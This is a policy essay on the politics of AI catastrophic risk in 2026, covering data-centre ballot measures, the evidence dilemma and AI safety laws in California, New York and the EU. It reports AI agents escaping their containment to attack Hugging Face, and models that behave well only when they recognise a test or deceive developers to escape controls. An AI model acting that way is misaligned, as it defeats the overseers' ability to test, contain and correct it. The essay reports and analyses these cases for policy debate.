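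Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives. Jain expects opinion to move quickly after that, as it did on abortion when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make AI a priority. This fits the first claim, but there are other explanations. People may say extinction is likely without really believing it, or believe it but doubt that their vote could prevent it.

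### Voting on data centres

American voters acted on AI indirectly in November 2026, by voting on data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI systems, among other uses. Ballotpedia and CNBC counted 41 local measures to restrict them, in ten states. Voters sided against the industry in all but one, as The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports.

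Other trackers give different totals. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gives 45 measures, and Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a later count of 44 restrictions approved. The exception in every count was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a rule that would have required public hearings on large industrial projects.

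At least six of the data center ballot measures were outright bans, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), and two Ohio cities, Urbana and Hubbard, passed theirs with 76% and 77% of the vote. Elsewhere voters approved temporary pauses, limits on energy use, or a rule that the public must approve each project. Some votes were only advisory.

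People who opposed data centres talked mostly about local harms. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) quotes an organizer in northern Florida who heard about utility bills and data centres on almost every doorstep, and also describes worries about water and air pollution. In a September survey described in Ipsos' *Latest U.S. opinion polls* (2026), 69% of Americans were concerned about the growth of data centres. Of those, 50% worried about local water supplies, 41% about the electrical grid and 35% about their bills.

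The contrast with extinction seems to support the idea that voters respond to harms they can see. Many of these towns voted on proposed projects before any harm had reached them. But they could already see such harm in other places, such as Memphis, where residents had been fighting pollution from a data centre owned by Elon Musk's company xAI.

The contrast also has other explanations. Residents could vote on a data centre because local governments control land use, and more than half the measures began as citizens' initiatives. No town can hold a useful vote on superintelligence. Most residents also lose little by refusing a data centre, since the company can build it elsewhere and they can still use AI.

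Some people may have used the local vote to express a wider fear of AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and that these voters opposed a data centre in their community, while those who expected AI to help society were more open to one. If these votes were a protest against AI, they were a weak way to reduce the danger. Analysts quoted by The Free Press Journal thought projects might move to other states.

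AI also seems to have mattered in the congressional races. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and CBS found that data centres were a major factor for over half. These findings may not be independent, because American networks often share an exit poll. NBC's question also combined AI with data centres, so we can't tell from it how many voters were thinking of dangers from AI itself. For comparison, CBS News (2026) reported that the cost of living and government corruption were each a major factor for about nine in ten voters.

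Several winning candidates had campaigned against data centres, including Sherrod Brown, the new senator from Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, the new governor of Texas. Both are Democrats who won when President Trump's approval rating was 38%, so it is unclear how much the issue helped them. Pew's survey is better evidence of politicians' incentives, which are clearer on this issue than on most. It found that 61% of voters disliked leaders who supported nearby data centres and only 8% liked such leaders.

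### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics often argue that warnings about extinction distract from harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination and misinformation. This is plausible if attention is scarce. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), with three experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

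Different groups of participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms, or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Every group worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

Hoes and Gilardi measured concern soon after people had read a few headlines, and did not make them choose between concerns. A legislature has limited time, so a bill on superintelligence might still displace one on discrimination. But the 2026 elections give no sign that warnings of extinction distracted the public from local harms. Two months after researchers warned that AI might kill everyone, voters were restricting data centres because of their water and electricity use. The experiments did not test whether attention to local harms reduces attention to extinction.

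### The evidence dilemma

Governments that want to regulate AI also have to decide how much evidence to wait for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote with the backing of about 30 countries, calls this the *evidence dilemma*. AI changes faster than researchers can study its effects. A government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

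This resembles the Collingridge dilemma, but with AI, regulators may not be able to learn what they need to know even later. The report notes that models have become better at telling a test from real use. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, more testing could increase regulators' confidence without improving safety.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, faced the dilemma in 2024, when he vetoed a bill on AI safety because he wanted rules with a firmer basis in evidence. He then asked a group of academics what that basis should be. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that governments can use theory, simulations, adversarial tests (in which experts try to make a system misbehave) and comparisons with other technologies, as well as evidence of harms that have already happened. The report points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon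 explode to know that it would do enormous damage.

The behavior of a superintelligent AI is harder to predict than a nuclear explosion. Physicists could predict a nuclear explosion because they had a well-tested theory of how nuclei release energy, and they still got the yield of the Castle Bravo test badly wrong. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a superintelligent AI would do. Simulations and adversarial tests can show that a particular system is able to deceive people or break into computers, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a more capable system will take over the world.

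The report compares AI companies to tobacco companies, which knew more about the dangers of smoking than they told the public, and to oil companies, which had their own research on climate change. If the people who know most about a product have a reason to keep quiet, a lack of public evidence of harm is weak evidence that it is safe. These comparisons are a good argument for making AI companies disclose what they know, but not a reason to think they are hiding proof of a coming catastrophe.

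Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell take the argument further in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They think that demanding a lot of evidence before any regulation will delay action on some dangers much more than others, though they don't object to using evidence. Companies choose what to disclose, researchers find some harms easier to measure than others, and harms with precedents leave more evidence than harms without them. A seemingly neutral rule such as "regulate when the evidence is strong" therefore favours action on familiar harms. It also gives companies a reason not to look for harms. Casper and his colleagues compare the demand for more evidence to tobacco companies' calls for more research, which were meant to delay regulation.

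Taken alone, this argument could justify regulating on the strength of any frightening story, because a lack of evidence would never count against a fear. Wildavsky's objection to precaution would then apply in full. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell mostly avoid this problem because the first measures they ask for produce evidence. They list 15 goals for this kind of regulation, such as making developers document their systems and report incidents.

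Rules like these make the dilemma less severe. It is worst if governments can only wait for evidence and can't speed it up. Waiting helps only if tests are good enough at detecting real dangers, and a disclosure rule could improve the tests. Such a rule would also do little harm if the danger turned out not to be real.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, writing with Rishi Bommasani, disagree with many of the people who warn of extinction. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organizations adapt slowly, and that this will limit the pace of AI's effects more than the technology does. They want governments to reform institutions, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

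There is a good case for this because hospitals that can work without their computers, and software companies that fix flaws quickly, are valuable whether an attack comes from a criminal, a foreign state or an AI.

The disagreement is mainly about how fast AI will change society. If the change takes decades, there will be many small failures to learn from, and resilience will be a good strategy. If AI systems automate research into better AI, their abilities could grow faster than institutions can adapt. Kapoor and his co-authors take that prospect seriously but don't assume it ends in superintelligence. If it did end that way, resilience might come too late. Nobody can yet say with confidence who is right about the pace, but both sides have reason to want more information about what is happening inside AI companies.

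### What legislatures enacted

Several legislatures passed laws on the most capable AI models before anything like a catastrophe had happened, so democracies can regulate in advance. Most of these laws require companies to disclose information, and few restrict what they may build or release.

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was an exception. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have needed a written safety plan, yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down completely. They could not have released a model that carried an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly severe harm. Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, so it would miss dangerous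 small ones, and that its rules did not depend on where people used a model.

A year later he signed SB 53, which dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and a report with each new model. They must tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers.

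New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amended version is close to California's law. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

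The European Union regulates behaviour more directly. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required all developers of general-purpose models to document them. If training a model took more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and its developer has to test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine companies under the Act and order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

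| Law | What companies have to disclose | What they have to do or avoid |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Safety plans, audits, incidents | Release no unreasonably dangerous model, and be able to shut models down |
| SB 53 (signed in 2025) | Safety plans, reports on new models, incidents | Follow their own published plans |
| RAISE Act (signed in 2025, then amended) | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Follow their own published plans |
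| EU rules for general-purpose models (in force since 2025) | Technical documents, a summary of training data, incidents | Test the riskiest models, reduce the risks and keep the models secure |

The duty to follow a published plan limits what a company can do, but the company writes the plan and can change it. The European rules leave companies some of the same freedom, because under the code of practice that most leading developers have signed, each company proposes its own definition of acceptable risk.

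In both American states, legislators passed a ban on dangerous releases, but it failed once it reached the governor. The disclosure rules survived. This fits the historical cases, in which governments acted early when the cost was low. Publishing a safety plan costs a large company very little, but holding back a finished model could cost it billions.

The fines are also small in California. A violation of SB 53 can cost at most $1 million. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, that is

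$1 million ÷ $20 billion = 0.005%

The European maximum is 3% of worldwide revenue, which would be $600 million for the same company. Even that is tiny compared with the harm of a global catastrophe, so these penalties do little to reduce underdeterrence. But regulators can use them to punish a missing report or a broken promise long before any catastrophe, while the company still exists and can pay.

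Incident reports could become the AI industry's version of the nuclear precursor programme, but California's SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm, such as a death or an injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a higher risk of catastrophe. Many near misses would fit none of the four. Most of the nuclear programme's lessons came from failures that hurt nobody, so a reporting law for AI would probably need to cover such failures too.

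Neither state law sets a level of danger at which a company has to stop, so an alarming report could go unheeded, like the warnings before Three Mile Island and Katrina. The federal government can act without such a law. *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Mythos later returned in a limited form with new safeguards. This intervention restricted a company far more than anything in the state laws, but it depended on officials' judgement in one case, and a different administration might not have intervened.

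### The break-in of July and the warnings of September

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped the environment meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads some of Anthropic's safety research, agreed that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. According to TheWrap, he added that the risk from present models was low and that the worry was superintelligence.

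These look like good candidates for focusing events. The break-in was sudden and widely reported, and it was a smaller version of what people fear, with AI systems acting against the wishes of those in charge. The warnings came from people who know the technology well and had little to gain by frightening the public.

Most voters nevertheless did not change their priorities. Gallup's figure for technology stayed at 1% from August to October, and the Reuters/Ipsos figure for belief in the danger was only slightly higher in October 2026 than a year earlier. One reason may be that many people already believed in the danger. Another is that the break-in did not hurt anyone most voters knew, and people could see it either as a disaster that almost happened or as one that did not happen.

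The events had more effect on people who already worked on AI. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported a call for governments to set up a coordinated way to slow risky jumps in capability. Scribner reports that both companies said they had paused some development over safety concerns, then resumed it with new safeguards. OpenAI also rewrote its safety rules after the break-in, adding stronger monitoring and security. According to Common Dreams, many people in the industry supported *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for the United States to lead in building an international regulator.

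These steps are voluntary, so the companies can reverse them. Each has a reason to do so if a rival doesn't slow down, the same problem countries have with any global public good. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they race to build the technology first. Government rules could solve this within one country, but companies in other countries would still be free to race.

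Several legislators had already proposed rules for advanced AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on advanced models until a federal regulator had written safety rules. Representative Ted Lieu wanted to require every developer to be able to shut down its models, as SB 1047 would have required in California. In Britain, the Labour member of Parliament Alex Sobel proposed a bill to ban superintelligence, which it defines as a system that could disempower the state.

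The September warnings were only partly responsible for this. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill the week before Coxon's announcement, and Congress was already considering others. The warnings publicized the bills and brought in new supporters, and Sanders called on senators to meet about the danger. This fits Birkland's theory that a focusing event helps organized groups that already have proposals. The break-in came before the Sanders bill and may have helped prompt it, since Sanders cited stories about companies losing control of their technology.

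The bills would restrict conduct much more than the laws states had passed, and they met stronger opposition. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called the ban a "profound mistake" and argued that China would go on developing AI whatever the United States did. A US ban would then leave the danger in place and give China the lead. This objection is serious for a ban in one country, but weaker against a treaty or rules that only require developers to disclose information. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has proposed a disclosure rule under which developers would post details of their training runs in a public database.

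President Trump rejected a ban, arguing that America should lead the race. Supporters would need to change his mind or win a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress to override his veto. When the warnings came, the United States had no mandatory national framework for AI safety, only a voluntary White House arrangement that could give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models.

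On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Unlike liability for a global catastrophe, a case like this lets a court examine a company's precautions after a small failure. If California wins, other developers will have a financial reason to prevent break-ins, but they could still neglect worse failures.

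California, New York and the European Union had already passed AI laws when Greg Jensen, chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater, predicted in September that governments would do nothing until AI started killing people. His prediction is closer to the truth for laws that would stop a company from building something dangerous. Bills in Congress that have not passed by 3 January 2027, when the newly elected members take office, will have to be reintroduced.
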